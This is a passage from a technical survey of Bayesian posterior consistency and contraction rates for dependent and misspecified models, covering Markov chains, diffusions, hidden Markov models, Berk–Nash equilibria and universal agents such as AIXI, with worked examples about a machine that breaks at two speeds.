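With the tests and the variance bound in place, Ghosal and van der Vaart adapt the general rate theorem. Let B be the set of candidates whose KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the long-run distribution, is at most εₙ²/2, and whose log-likelihood ratios for a single step have a moment of some order s > 2 of at most a constant times εₙˢ. Slower mixing makes that constant smaller. Theorem 5 then has three conditions besides stationarity, mixing and the two bounds above:

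- Complexity: for every ε > εₙ, at most exp(nεₙ²) balls of radius ε/16 cover the part of the sieve within ε of the truth.
- Prior mass: for every large j, the candidates in the sieve at distance between (j − 1)εₙ and jεₙ have at most exp(Knεₙ²j²/8) times the prior probability of B.
- Remainder: the prior probability outside the sieve, divided by that of B, shrinks faster than exp(−2nεₙ²).

The posterior then contracts at rate εₙ in the distance d. For the machine, which has one unknown number, the theorem gives the usual rate n^(−1/2).

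The strength of the conclusion depends on the distance d. Averaging the two bounds on multi-step transition probabilities over starting states drawn from the long-run distribution Q gives upper and lower bounds on Q in terms of ν. So for every candidate, ν matches the long-run frequencies of the states up to constant factors, and any set of states that the chain never visits has weight zero under ν.

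Rarely visited states have almost no weight in the average distance. Suppose the posterior has contracted to a ball of radius 0.01, so the average squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.0001. The squared distance at a single state can be as large as 2, so a model in that ball can be completely wrong about states with a total weight of 0.00005. If the machine catches fire on one step in 20,000, a model in the ball can still be wrong about everything that happens after a fire. A million steps contain only about 50 fires to learn from, even if they contain plenty of data on ordinary operation.

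### Learning a nonlinear autoregression

Ghosal and van der Vaart apply the theorem to a process in which the next state is f(x) plus standard normal noise, where x is the current state and f is an unknown function. They assume that |f| is at most M and that f is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds a fixed limit. Whatever the current state, the next one is then normal with a mean between −M and M. This gives the bounds for Birgé's tests with k = l = 1 and makes the mixing coefficients fall exponentially. The KL divergence per step is half the average squared difference between the true function and a candidate, so the problem is like ordinary regression, except that each input is the previous state of the process.

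Their prior divides an interval from −A to A into m cells and gives f an independent, uniformly distributed height on each, with f equal to zero outside the interval. If A is fixed, approximating a Lipschitz function by steps causes an error of order 1/m, and learning m heights from n observations adds an error of order √(m/n). The two are equal when m is about n^(1/3), which gives an error of n^(−1/3). This is the best possible rate for Lipschitz functions, so a tenfold smaller error takes 1,000 times as much data. Because A has to grow with n, the rate they prove is n^(−1/3)(log n)^(1/2).

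Xing (2008), in *Convergence rates of posterior distributions for observations without the iid structure*, improved this to n^(−1/3)(log n)^(1/6). At a million observations the logarithmic factor falls from about 3.7 to about 1.5, ignoring constants. Ghosal and van der Vaart compare a weighted ball of heights with an unweighted one, which adds an extra logarithmic factor because cells near ±A have very little weight in d. Xing's neighbourhoods use the same weighted norm throughout, so the weights cancel.

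Xing's theorem requires each candidate's transition density p(y|x) to lie between two multiples of one function r(y), whatever the current state x. The lower bound means that at every step there is a fixed chance that the next state doesn't depend on the current one, so the influence of the starting state decays exponentially fast, even though Xing presents the theorem as one for chains that may be neither stationary nor mixing. The theorem's advantages are that the chain can start anywhere and that nobody has to calculate mixing coefficients.

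The example also shows that the rate depends little on rare states. With a million observations, Xing's choice of A is about 4.1, so every function the prior allows is zero beyond that point, whatever the true f is there. If M = 1, the chain goes beyond 4.1 on at most about one step in 1,000, and the prior's error there is too small to affect the rate.

### Continuous motion seen at intervals

Many physical systems move continuously while a sensor records them only now and then. A standard model is the diffusion

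dXₜ = b(Xₜ) dt + dWₜ,

in which the drift b(x) is the average velocity at position x and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The positions recorded every Δ units of time form a Markov chain, so the theorems for chains apply in principle. The trouble is that the transition density over an interval Δ usually has no explicit formula, which makes conditions on it hard to check.

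van der Meulen and van Zanten (2013), in *Consistent nonparametric Bayesian inference for discretely observed scalar diffusions*, replaced these conditions with ones on the drift alone. The candidate drifts must share a common bound, and on any bounded interval there must be a common limit on how abruptly they change. The prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true drift, measured by the squared difference averaged over the long-run distribution. The posterior is then weakly consistent. Roughly, this means that the agent's predictions of averages one interval ahead converge to the true ones.

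The one-interval transition probabilities determine the drift b, even though the sensor records nothing between readings. Applying them repeatedly gives the distribution after many intervals, which tends to the long-run distribution. If π is the long-run density, then b = π′/(2π). For instance, if the long-run distribution is standard normal, the drift must be −x/2.

The theorem gives no rate because Birgé's tests need lower bounds on transition probabilities, which don't seem to hold for diffusions in general. Richard Nickl and Jakob Söhl later proved rates in *Nonparametric Bayesian posterior contraction rates for discretely observed scalar diffusions* (2015).

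The formula for b requires the noise level, which is 1 in this model. If the noise level is unknown, the interval between readings can greatly affect how many are needed. For example, a process with drift −x and noise variance 2 per unit of time has the same standard normal long-run distribution as one with drift −2x and noise variance 4. They differ only in how quickly the influence of past positions fades. With one reading per unit of time, about 150 readings are enough to favour the true process by 100 to 1. With one reading every ten units, successive positions are almost independent under both processes, and about 4.5 billion readings are needed.

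The total information about the drift depends on how long the observation lasts, not on how many readings it includes. Over a short interval Δ, the drift moves the position by about b(x)Δ and the noise moves it by about √Δ, so each reading gives information about the drift in proportion to Δ. With a noise level of 1, learning a constant drift to within 0.1 takes 100 units of time, whether the sensor records a hundred readings or a million.

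Abraham (2018), in *Nonparametric Bayesian posterior contraction rates for scalar diffusions with high-frequency data*, studies diffusions with periodic coefficients and a known noise level, sampled more frequently as the number of observations grows. The posterior contracts around the true drift at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, and the prior adapts to both the smoothness of the drift and the sampling frequency.

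### Hidden states

In a hidden Markov model, the state follows a Markov chain but isn't observed directly, and each reading depends only on the current state. Suppose the machine is behind a wall, and the only sign of its condition is a warning light that comes on with probability 0.1 when it works and 0.9 when it is broken. The light is on 23% of the time. After a step with the light on, it is on again 39% of the time, because a broken machine often stays broken. An observer can infer from this persistence that the light depends on a hidden state that carries over from one step to the next.

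Inferring more than that is harder. The four unknowns are the chances of breakage and repair and the chance that the light is on in each state. The frequencies of pairs of successive readings give only two numbers, how often the light is on and how often it is on twice in a row, so many different machines fit them perfectly. The frequencies of triples give four numbers, which are usually enough. Even then, swapping the names of the two states does not change the distribution of the readings, so the posterior can at best be consistent up to relabelling.

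In some cases, no amount of data can identify the model's parameters. If the chances of breakage and repair are both 0.5, the machine's condition at each step is independent of the last one, and the light behaves like a fair coin, as it would if it had no connection to the machine. Surplus states, which Gassiat and Rousseau studied, cause a similar problem. If the model allows three states and the machine has two, the third can be a copy of one of the others, or a state that the machine never enters and whose outgoing transition probabilities can be anything.

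*Posterior consistency for nonparametric hidden Markov models with finite state space* (Vernet, 2013) studies models with finitely many hidden states, without assuming a parametric form for the distributions of the observations. It proves that the posterior concentrates on the true transition matrix and, in the weak topology, on the true observation distributions. Vernet believed this to be the first such result. *Non Parametric Hidden Markov Models with Finite State Space* (2015) gives contraction rates for the joint density of several consecutive observations. These rates measure how well the learned model predicts observations. They imply rates for the transition probabilities only if models that predict observations equally well must have nearly the same transition probabilities.

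The theorem in *Posterior consistency for partially observed Markov models* (Douc, Olsson and Roueff, 2016) covers a wider class of models. The likelihood of the readings is a sum over every path the hidden states could have taken, so a condition on its KL divergence would be hard to verify. The theorem's condition on the prior instead uses the KL divergence between the underlying transition densities, which is easy to calculate. Ignoring part of the data can't increase a KL divergence, so models that are close when the states are visible are also close when they are hidden. An observer who sees only the warning light therefore needs at least the 150 steps that are enough when the machine's state is visible, and more if the light is unreliable.

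The prior condition bounds the denominator of the posterior from below. Under further mild assumptions, the posterior is consistent whenever the maximum likelihood estimator is. An agent learning a model with hidden states can therefore rely on the large literature on maximum likelihood, including its identifiability conditions.

### Sensors with a memory

In these models the dependence comes from the system itself, but measurement errors can also be dependent. *Posterior Consistency under dependent errors in non-linear inverse problems* (Jambhale, 2026) considers systems governed by partial differential equations, such as a flowing fluid. Several sensors take readings at random positions at a series of times. Errors are independent between sensors but may be correlated over time within each sensor.

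Jambhale requires two bounds that don't depend on the number of readings, one on the largest eigenvalue of the errors' covariance matrix and one on the row sums of absolute values in its inverse. If each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, both quantities stay below 19 times their value for independent errors. Averaging many readings is then about as accurate as averaging one-nineteenth as many independent readings. A sensor with a permanent offset violates the first bound, because averaging more readings doesn't remove the offset. Jambhale has a weaker condition for systems whose average value is known in advance. In the fluid example, the velocity averages zero over the whole region, so a sensor whose readings average 0.3 must have an offset of about 0.3.

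The first proof gives a slower rate than the rate for independent errors. Jambhale explains that the posterior mean is already accurate enough to serve as a starting point for better tests, which recover the faster rate.

The theorem covers two examples. For the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the posterior concentrates on the true viscosity and initial velocities. In the other example, a substance spreads and reacts in a medium, and the unknown is the diffusivity, which is how easily the substance spreads at each location. The diffusivity at a point has no effect when the concentration is the same all around that point, because there is no net flow there. Jambhale therefore assumes that every location has a concentration gradient for part of the observation period. Most initial distributions satisfy this assumption, and an experimenter who controls the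 initial distribution can, without knowing the diffusivity, choose one that is certain to satisfy it.

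## 2006 onwards: when the true dynamics lie outside the model

Most results so far assume that the prior covers the true dynamics, at least in the sense of KL support. Few learned dynamics models meet this condition. For example, a designer may leave out a relevant variable or wrongly assume that the noise is constant, which makes every candidate model wrong. The posterior usually still concentrates as data accumulate, but for an agent, where it concentrates depends on how the agent behaves.

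### Berk's theorem

In 1966 Robert Berk showed, for independent data, that the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the truth is p₀, the log-likelihood ratio of candidate p to candidate q grows on average by K(p₀, q) − K(p₀, p) per observation. Because this rate depends only on the difference between the two divergences, the posterior can become just as narrow when the best candidate is very far from the truth as when it is exactly right.

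Two candidates can also be equally wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, with even prior odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the agent's odds are around 10⁶⁰ to one in favour of one candidate. As the flips continue, the agent switches infinitely often between near-certainty in 0.2 and near-certainty in 0.8.

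If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the posterior concentrates on 0.8, the closer candidate, but slowly. After 50 flips it still fails to favour 0.8 in about 10% of runs. This would almost never happen if the true chance were 0.8.

### Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the rate theorem of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart to this setting. The original proof uses the fact that the likelihood ratio of any candidate to the truth has expectation at most 1. Under misspecification, candidates are instead compared with p*, the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, and the expected ratio can exceed 1. For the coin with heads chance 0.6, suppose the candidates are 0.2 and 0.8, so that p* is 0.8. The likelihood ratio of 0.2 to 0.8 is 1/4 on heads and 4 on tails, so its expectation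 is 1.75 per flip. The bound on the numerator of Bayes' formula then grows with the number of flips instead of shrinking.

Raising the ratio to a power α between 0 and 1 solves the problem. The expectation becomes 0.6 × 4^(−α) + 0.4 × 4^α, which has its minimum, about 0.98, at α ≈ 0.15, so the bound after n flips is 0.98ⁿ. If the coin's chance of heads really is 0.8, the best power is 1/2 and the factor per flip is 0.80. By this measure, ruling out 0.2 takes about 11 times as much data when the model is wrong.

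The theorem assumes that p* has finite KL divergence from the truth and that p/p* has finite expectation for every candidate p. As before, εₙ tends to zero while nεₙ² tends to infinity. There are two main conditions:

- Prior mass: the candidates for which log(p*/p) has mean at most εₙ² under the truth, and mean square at most εₙ², have prior probability at least exp(−Lnεₙ²) for some constant L.
- Entropy: for every ε > εₙ, at most exp(nεₙ²) convex sets cover the candidates at distance between ε and 2ε from p*. For every p in these sets, some power α brings the expectation of (p/p*)^α down to exp(−ε²/4) or less.

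The posterior probability of the candidates farther than Mεₙ from p* then tends to zero for large enough M. The first condition concerns prior mass around the best candidate, since there may be none around the truth. In the second, a convex set contains every mixture of its members, including mixtures that the agent's model lacks. If the whole model is convex, ordinary covering numbers in a reweighted Hellinger distance are enough.

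One of their applications shows that a Bayesian who assumes normal errors can still learn the regression function consistently when the errors are not normal. So when a dynamics model is learned by regression, a wrong noise distribution need not spoil the predicted average next state.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the prior gives the best candidate KL support but the posterior still fails to concentrate around p* in total variation. De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, strengthen Walker's summability condition by requiring it to hold for every small power of the prior probabilities instead of just one. They recommend designing the prior to meet this stronger condition because a modeller can't know in advance whether the truth is among the candidates. For some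 common priors, the stronger condition is no more demanding than the original.

Even when the posterior settles on the best candidate, its width can be wrong. Suppose a robot's slip has standard deviation 2, but the model fixes it at 1. After n steps, the posterior for the average slip has standard deviation 1/√n, while the estimate's actual standard deviation is 2/√n. A 95% posterior interval then contains the true average in only 67% of experiments, and more data doesn't help. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews a common correction, which raises the likelihood to a power w called the learning rate. Here w = 1/4 gives the right width. With several parameters, a single w can't in general correct all the intervals.

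### A regression that goes wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen showed that misspecification can cause problems beyond the error bars. In their main experiment, each data point has probability 1/2 of being "easy", with all inputs and the output exactly zero. Otherwise, the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. The learner averages over linear models that use the first p inputs, for p from 0 to 50, and assumes the same noise variance for every point.

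This model contains the true regression function, and its best candidate uses four inputs and a noise variance of 1/40. But the posterior favoured models with many superfluous inputs. Until about 100 observations, its expected squared error was about three times that of the best candidate, and it was overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer when the model allowed up to 100 inputs. When the noise was constant, the same method worked very well and the extra inputs did no harm.

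This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over candidates. At an easy point the inputs are zero, so all the candidates predict zero whatever their coefficients. Elsewhere, candidates with different coefficients disagree. Averaging over many complicated candidates with low noise therefore gives narrow predictions at the easy points and wide ones elsewhere, which matches the real noise better than any single candidate can. Because of this match, Bayes' rule gives these candidates more weight. The averaged prediction does well on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each outcome, but its regression function is poor.

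Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, also lowers the learning rate. For each rate on a grid from 1 down to 2⁻⁸, the algorithm goes through the data in order and scores the posterior on the next point. The score is the average log loss of the individual candidates, weighted by the posterior, instead of the log loss of their averaged prediction, so spreading the posterior over candidates that disagree does not improve the score. The algorithm picks the rate with the lowest total. In a polynomial version of the experiment with 100 points, it chose about 0.4. In the main experiment it needed about twice as much data as with the correct model, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. Choosing the rate by the usual Bayesian criterion failed, as did the model selection criteria AIC and BIC. Cross-validation worked for choosing the rate when scored by squared error,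 but not by log loss.

They describe their data as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to learn whether similar things happen with real data. The effect weakened when the easy points varied slightly. Still, data from a robot that spends half its time parked would look rather similar, since a parked robot doesn't slip.

### One breaking probability for two speeds

An agent's own choices add a further complication. Suppose the agent running the machine assumes a single breaking probability θ for both speeds. The true values are 0.10 at slow speed and 0.30 at fast speed, so no candidate is right. Let f be the share of working steps on which the agent runs fast. The policy-weighted KL divergence of θ from the truth is

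(1 − f) × K(0.10, θ) + f × K(0.30, θ),

where K(a, θ) is the divergence between breaking chances a and θ. It is smallest at θ = 0.10 + 0.20f, the overall share of working steps that end in a breakage. The posterior settles there if f settles. An agent that always runs slow learns 0.10, one that always runs fast learns 0.30, and one that divides its time equally learns 0.20, which is wrong for both speeds.

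The estimate therefore depends on the policy, and it adjusts slowly when the policy changes. After 10,000 slow steps and then 1,000 fast ones, the posterior has mean about 0.118 and standard deviation about 0.003. The true risk of running fast is 59 standard deviations from that mean. Unlike in the well-specified cases of incomplete learning, where the agent lacked data about some action, the agent here has plenty of data on both speeds but combines them wrongly.

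The agent may still choose the best policy despite the error. With the earlier rewards of 2 for a fast step and 1 for a slow one, the agent always runs fast because its model assigns both the same risk. Its estimate goes to 0.30, and running fast is the best policy. Small changes in the rewards give very different results.

### Behaviour that undermines its own belief

Suppose a breakage at fast speed also ruins a part that costs 5. The agent expects 2 − 5θ from a fast step and 1 from a slow one, so it runs fast when its estimate of θ is below 0.20. But running fast pushes the estimate towards 0.30, and running slow pushes it towards 0.10, so the agent keeps switching. Its estimate approaches 0.20 and its share of fast steps approaches one half.

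Always running slow would earn 0.83 per step on average. The agent earns 0.54, about a third less, and its posterior keeps narrowing around 0.20. Planning ahead doesn't help, because under the agent's model both speeds are equally informative about θ.

In 1991, Yaw Nyarko published an example in which an agent with a wrong model never settles on an action. This happens whenever taking an action more often makes it look worse. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, found regularity in such cases by studying how often the agent takes each action. Their first theorem extends Berk's result to data that the agent's own actions generate. It assumes finitely many actions, a compact set of candidates, a prior that gives positive probability to every open set of them, and log-likelihood ratios that are continuous and not too extreme.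 After many steps, almost all the posterior probability is on candidates that nearly minimise the KL divergence, weighted by how often the agent has taken each action so far. This holds for any policy, even if the action frequencies never settle.

The belief is then approximately a function of the frequencies, so one can follow the frequencies alone. After n working steps, the next one changes f to

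f + (a − f)/(n + 1),

where a is 1 for a fast step and 0 for a slow one. With the ruined part, the agent runs fast when f is below one half and slow when it is above, so f moves towards one half from any starting point. Their second theorem makes this precise. Over long stretches, the frequencies follow solutions of a differential equation, or more exactly a differential inclusion, which allows several directions of movement when the agent is indifferent between actions.

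With three actions, the frequencies themselves can cycle. In one of their examples, each action raises a different one of three measurements, but the agent believes that its actions have no effect on them. It prefers action 2 when the first measurement looks highest, action 3 when the second does, and action 1 when the third does. The only equilibrium is to take each action a third of the time, but the frequencies move away from it and circle forever. Because step n changes the frequencies by only about 1/n, each cycle takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor. The agent's belief about the measurements also circles, so the posterior never converges.

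### Berk–Nash equilibrium

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), by Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, published in *Econometrica* in 2016, describes the combinations of behaviour and belief on which such an agent can settle. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief, and its belief puts all its weight on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence, weighted by that same behaviour. For the machine with the ruined part, dividing the steps equally between the two speeds while believing θ = 0.20 is an equilibrium, because at 0.20 the agent is indifferent between them. If the model is well specified, the definition reduces to the earlier self-confirming equilibrium.

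Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea to problems in which actions affect future states. The weights are now the long-run frequencies of state-action pairs under the agent's policy. In one example, a worker doesn't realise that layoffs are more likely when jobs are hard to find. The worker becomes too pessimistic about finding a new job and accepts wages that are too low.

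States also create a difficulty for planning. In equilibrium, the agent acts as if the average of its candidate transition models were the true one, which can make a plan look better than it is. For example, suppose a plan yields a reward of 1 only if an operation succeeds on the first try and fails on the second, and the agent gives even odds to "always succeeds" and "always fails". Under the averaged model each try succeeds with probability 1/2, so the plan seems worth 0.25, but it is worth 0 under either candidate. An agent that accounts for what it will learn from the first try values the plan at 0, so the value of experimentation, measured against the averaged model, can be negative. Esponda and Pouzo therefore show that steady states are equilibria if the agent is sufficiently impatient or thinks it has nothing left to learn.

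### Which equilibria last

A problem can have several equilibria. Suppose now that a slow step earns 3 if the machine survives it and nothing otherwise, while a fast step always earns 2.4. The agent runs slow when its estimate of the failure probability is below 0.20. Running slow gives an estimate of 0.10 and running fast gives 0.30, so each choice appears correct to an agent that makes it, and both are equilibria. Dividing steps equally between the two speeds is a third equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows.

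Running slow is actually better, at 2.25 per step against 1.5 for running fast. An agent with a uniform prior starts from an estimate of 0.5, so it runs fast first, and in about two-thirds of trials it ends up running fast forever.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove general results of this kind. An agent's actions can converge only to a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is a best response to every closest candidate, not just to some of them. It must be a best response to all of them because the posterior can keep swinging between tied candidates, as with the fair coin. If the action is also the only best response to each closest candidate, then for any probability below one, some initial beliefs lead the agent to the equilibrium with at least that probability. If the agent thinks that its actions don't affect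 the outcomes, it reaches each such equilibrium with positive probability from any initial belief. The agent with one breaking probability thinks this, so a different prior could change its chance of ending up at the wrong speed but not reduce it to zero.

Oscillating action frequencies are less of a worry when the agent has only two actions. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that in this case, under mild assumptions, the action frequency of an agent that maximises its immediate reward converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium with probability one.

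Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii studied stability for single agents and for groups whose members learn from each other. They compare candidates by the expectation of a power of their likelihood ratio, much as Kleijn and van der Vaart do. If that expectation is below 1 for every belief near an equilibrium, beliefs that start close enough to the equilibrium are likely to converge to it. They also found that when learning is slow, as when people learn mainly from watching each other, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a belief far from the truth.

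### What tests of fit can detect

A narrow posterior is no evidence that the model fits, so an agent has to check the fit separately, and a check on averages can miss a misfit. In the machine with the ruined part, the overall breakage rate is 0.20, exactly as the agent predicts, because the posterior has fitted that number. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the best candidate also predicts its own average squared error correctly, although the real noise variance is zero at the easy points and twice the candidate's value at the others.

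Splitting the data by speed reveals the error quickly. After 100 working steps at each speed, there are about 10 breakages at slow speed and 30 at fast speed, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 cases. An agent could also compare its model with a larger one that has a separate probability for each speed. With even prior odds and equal use of both speeds, the posterior odds reach 100 to 1 in favor of the larger model after about 200 working steps.

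Rewards provide another check, since the agent with the ruined part expects to earn 1 per working step and earns 0.75. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that a paid agent with a fixed, wrong transition model also overestimated its return on average.

Each of these checks tests for a particular kind of error. Jewson describes the usual practice, sensitivity analysis, as rerunning an analysis with somewhat different models to see whether the conclusions change. The alternatives are often just those that come to mind, and more systematic sensitivity analyses are rare. Jewson also notes that nobody can rule out misspecification even in some very complex models.

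The agent that always runs fast cannot discover its mistake by checking its data. Its estimate of 0.30 is correct for the only speed it uses, so the candidate θ = 0.30 and the true dynamics assign the same probability to every log it could produce. In the well-specified version of the problem, the posterior for slow running would stay wide, but here its variance goes to zero. Running slow for 100 working steps would probably reveal the mistake, but under its model the agent has no reason to try this.

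## 2010 to 2025: Bayesian agents in unrestricted environments

The agent with one breaking probability failed because its set of candidates was too small, and one remedy is a far larger set. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent whose prior covers every environment that a program can compute. These environments need not be Markov or stationary, and the agent may never see the same situation twice, so the theorems about Markov chains no longer apply. The remaining assumption is a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. This guarantees accurate on-path predictions but not good actions.

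### Merging of opinions

The guarantee goes back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who in 1962 studied two observers with different beliefs watching the same data. They started from a result Blackwell published in 1957. Suppose one observer thinks that the decimal digits of a number between 0 and 1 are independent and equally likely, while the other assigns the number some other probability density. The first k digits confine the number to an interval of length 10⁻ᵏ, on which the density is usually almost flat. So as k grows, the second observer's forecast of the remaining digits approaches the first's.

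The general theorem requires absolute continuity, meaning that any event the observer considers impossible must also have probability zero under the truth. The observer's forecast of the entire future then converges to the true one in total variation, for almost every data sequence (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) paraphrase the condition for two agents as saying that they agree about which events are possible.

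An agent with a uniform prior on the slow-speed breakage chance learns to forecast the next step accurately, but not the entire future. If the true chance is 0.10, the event that the long-run share of breakages is exactly 0.10 has probability one under the truth and zero under the agent's beliefs, however much data it sees. *Compatible Measures and Merging* compares full merging, which covers the entire future, with a weaker kind that covers only the near future. A grain of truth is enough for full merging, because any event with probability zero under the agent's mixture must have probability zero under every candidate with positive weight, including the true one.

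### A finite total error

A grain of truth also limits the agent's total on-path error, as in the earlier example with a prior weight of 1/100, and the limit holds in any environment. Let μ be the true environment, w its prior weight and ξ the agent's own prediction, the average of all candidates weighted by the prior. Since μ is one term in that average and no term is negative,

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w × μ(x₁…xₙ)

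for every sequence of observations, given the actions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, express this as an upper limit of 1/w on the ratio of μ to ξ. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore at most ln(1/w). Its expectation under the truth is a KL divergence, and because the probability of a sequence is a product of one-step probabilities, that divergence is a sum over steps. Write Kₜ for the divergence of the agent's prediction at step t from the truth. Then, for every n,

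E[K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ] ≤ ln(1/w).

As before, the bound holds however the agent acts. If w is one in a million, the expected total is at most 13.8 nats over all time, and the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 is at most 138.

The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, so it allows a large error on an event that happens only once. Suppose a machine is programmed to lock permanently at step N, and the agent gives each N a prior probability of 1/(N(N+1)). If N is 1,000, the true environment has a prior weight w of about one in a million. At each step k before the lock, the agent gives locking a probability of 1/(k+1), and the errors on these steps add up to 6.9 nats. The lock itself, to which the agent gave a probability of 1/1,001, adds another 6.9 nats. The total is exactly ln(1/w), and the error exceeds 0.1 nats on only ten steps, the first nine and the thousandth.

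None of this identifies the true environment, because the data can't rule out environments that differ from it only in the effects of untried actions. In an unrestricted class, trying an action once isn't enough either. In a Markov model, a hundred fast runs are evidence about the next one, but an unrestricted class includes environments in which fast running becomes dangerous after the hundredth run. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, observe that the posterior generally concentrates on environments that look the same as the true one, instead of on the true one. The posterior weight of the true environment almost surely doesn't tend to zero, and later work on safety uses this fact.

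### AIXI

Hutter's agent, AIXI, has a prior that gives an environment a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For an environment with K = 1,000, the total error is therefore at most about 693 nats. At every step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its mixture. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no algorithm converges to AIXI, though some algorithms converge to agents that are within any chosen ε of optimal.

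The weights depend on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine. This hardly matters for prediction, because translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language matters a great deal for action. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but generally not those of actions it doesn't take.

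An agent is asymptotically optimal if the expected future reward of its policy approaches that of the best policy available from the same point. Laurent Orseau proved in work of 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The trouble is that it stops exploring. A simplified version of an example by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues shows how this happens to a Bayesian agent:

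- A safe action always pays 0.5.
- A test pays nothing on the step it takes. In environment k, any test from step k onwards unlocks an action that pays 1 per step forever.
- In environment ∞, tests never unlock anything.

Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to environment ∞ and 1/(2k(k+1)) to each environment k, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best plan is to test at step 3 and, if that fails, again at step 14. If both tests fail, the agent gives probability 1/16 to the upgrade appearing later. A test is worthwhile only if it has at least a 1/9 chance of success, so the agent never tests again. If the true environment is 1,000, the agent earns half of what it could, forever.

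Other priors on this class lead to the same failure, provided that environment ∞ has positive probability. The later a test fails, the less probable a later upgrade becomes, so the agent eventually stops testing and misses any upgrade that appears afterwards. Easley and Kiefer's discounting agents also stop experimenting too early, but in their problems the unknown is fixed and enough tests would reveal it, whereas here no finite number of tests can rule out a later upgrade.

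### The dogmatic prior

In that example the agent at least tries the test twice. Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which AIXI never explores at all. Take any computable policy, such as always running the machine slow. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows this policy, but pays zero forever after the first departure from it. Give this "hell" environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. (The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than one.)

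While the agent runs slow, both parts predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change, and with ε = 0.1 the posterior probability of hell stays at 10/11. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, departing from the policy can then be worth at most the remaining 1/11, or 0.09, so the agent departs only if it expects the policy to earn no more than that. If a fast step gives a reward of 1 and a slow one 0.5, running slow earns about 0.42 per step on average, so the agent never runs fast, even though that would earn 0.625.

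The construction multiplies the ordinary weights by 0.05, so every computable environment still has positive weight under this prior, and the bound on total prediction error grows by only 3 nats. A change of prior that barely affects prediction can make the agent follow almost any policy.

One can object that nobody would choose such a prior, but Leike and Hutter know of no criterion that picks out a natural universal machine, and the upgrade example goes wrong even without a strange prior. They do call another of their constructions unnatural. It is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps, and it scrambles the agent's actions with an unknown m-bit string, so that every policy looks equally good.

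### Traps

More exploration doesn't fully solve the problem, because some actions can't be undone. Suppose the machine has two unmarked switches. One doubles its output and the other destroys the machine, and the agent can't tell which is which beforehand. An agent that presses a switch destroys the machine in one of the two possible environments, and an agent that never presses one forgoes the doubled output in both. If a class of environments contains such traps, every agent's worst-case regret grows in proportion to time.

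Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalize falling into a trap, because once the machine is destroyed, every action earns zero and is therefore optimal. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues also point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap, because the trap might contain "hidden treasure".

Results about regret therefore need an assumption that rules out traps. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy, while another follows the best policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values after step t vanishes as t grows. Recoverability depends on the discounting as well as the environment. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, a broken machine reduces future value by the same proportion at step 1,000,000 as at step 1, so even the ordinary machine is not recoverable. If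 the agent looks further ahead as time passes, the loss from a repair that takes two steps on average eventually becomes negligible.

### Exploring by sampling

Thompson sampling draws one environment from the posterior, follows that environment's best policy for a while, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the optimal value tends to zero in every environment of the class.

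- The class is countable and gives the true environment positive prior probability.
- There are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the discount weights have a finite sum.
- The agent follows each draw for long enough to cover all but a vanishing share of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering all but 1% takes 44 steps.

The environments can be non-Markov, and the theorem doesn't require recoverability.

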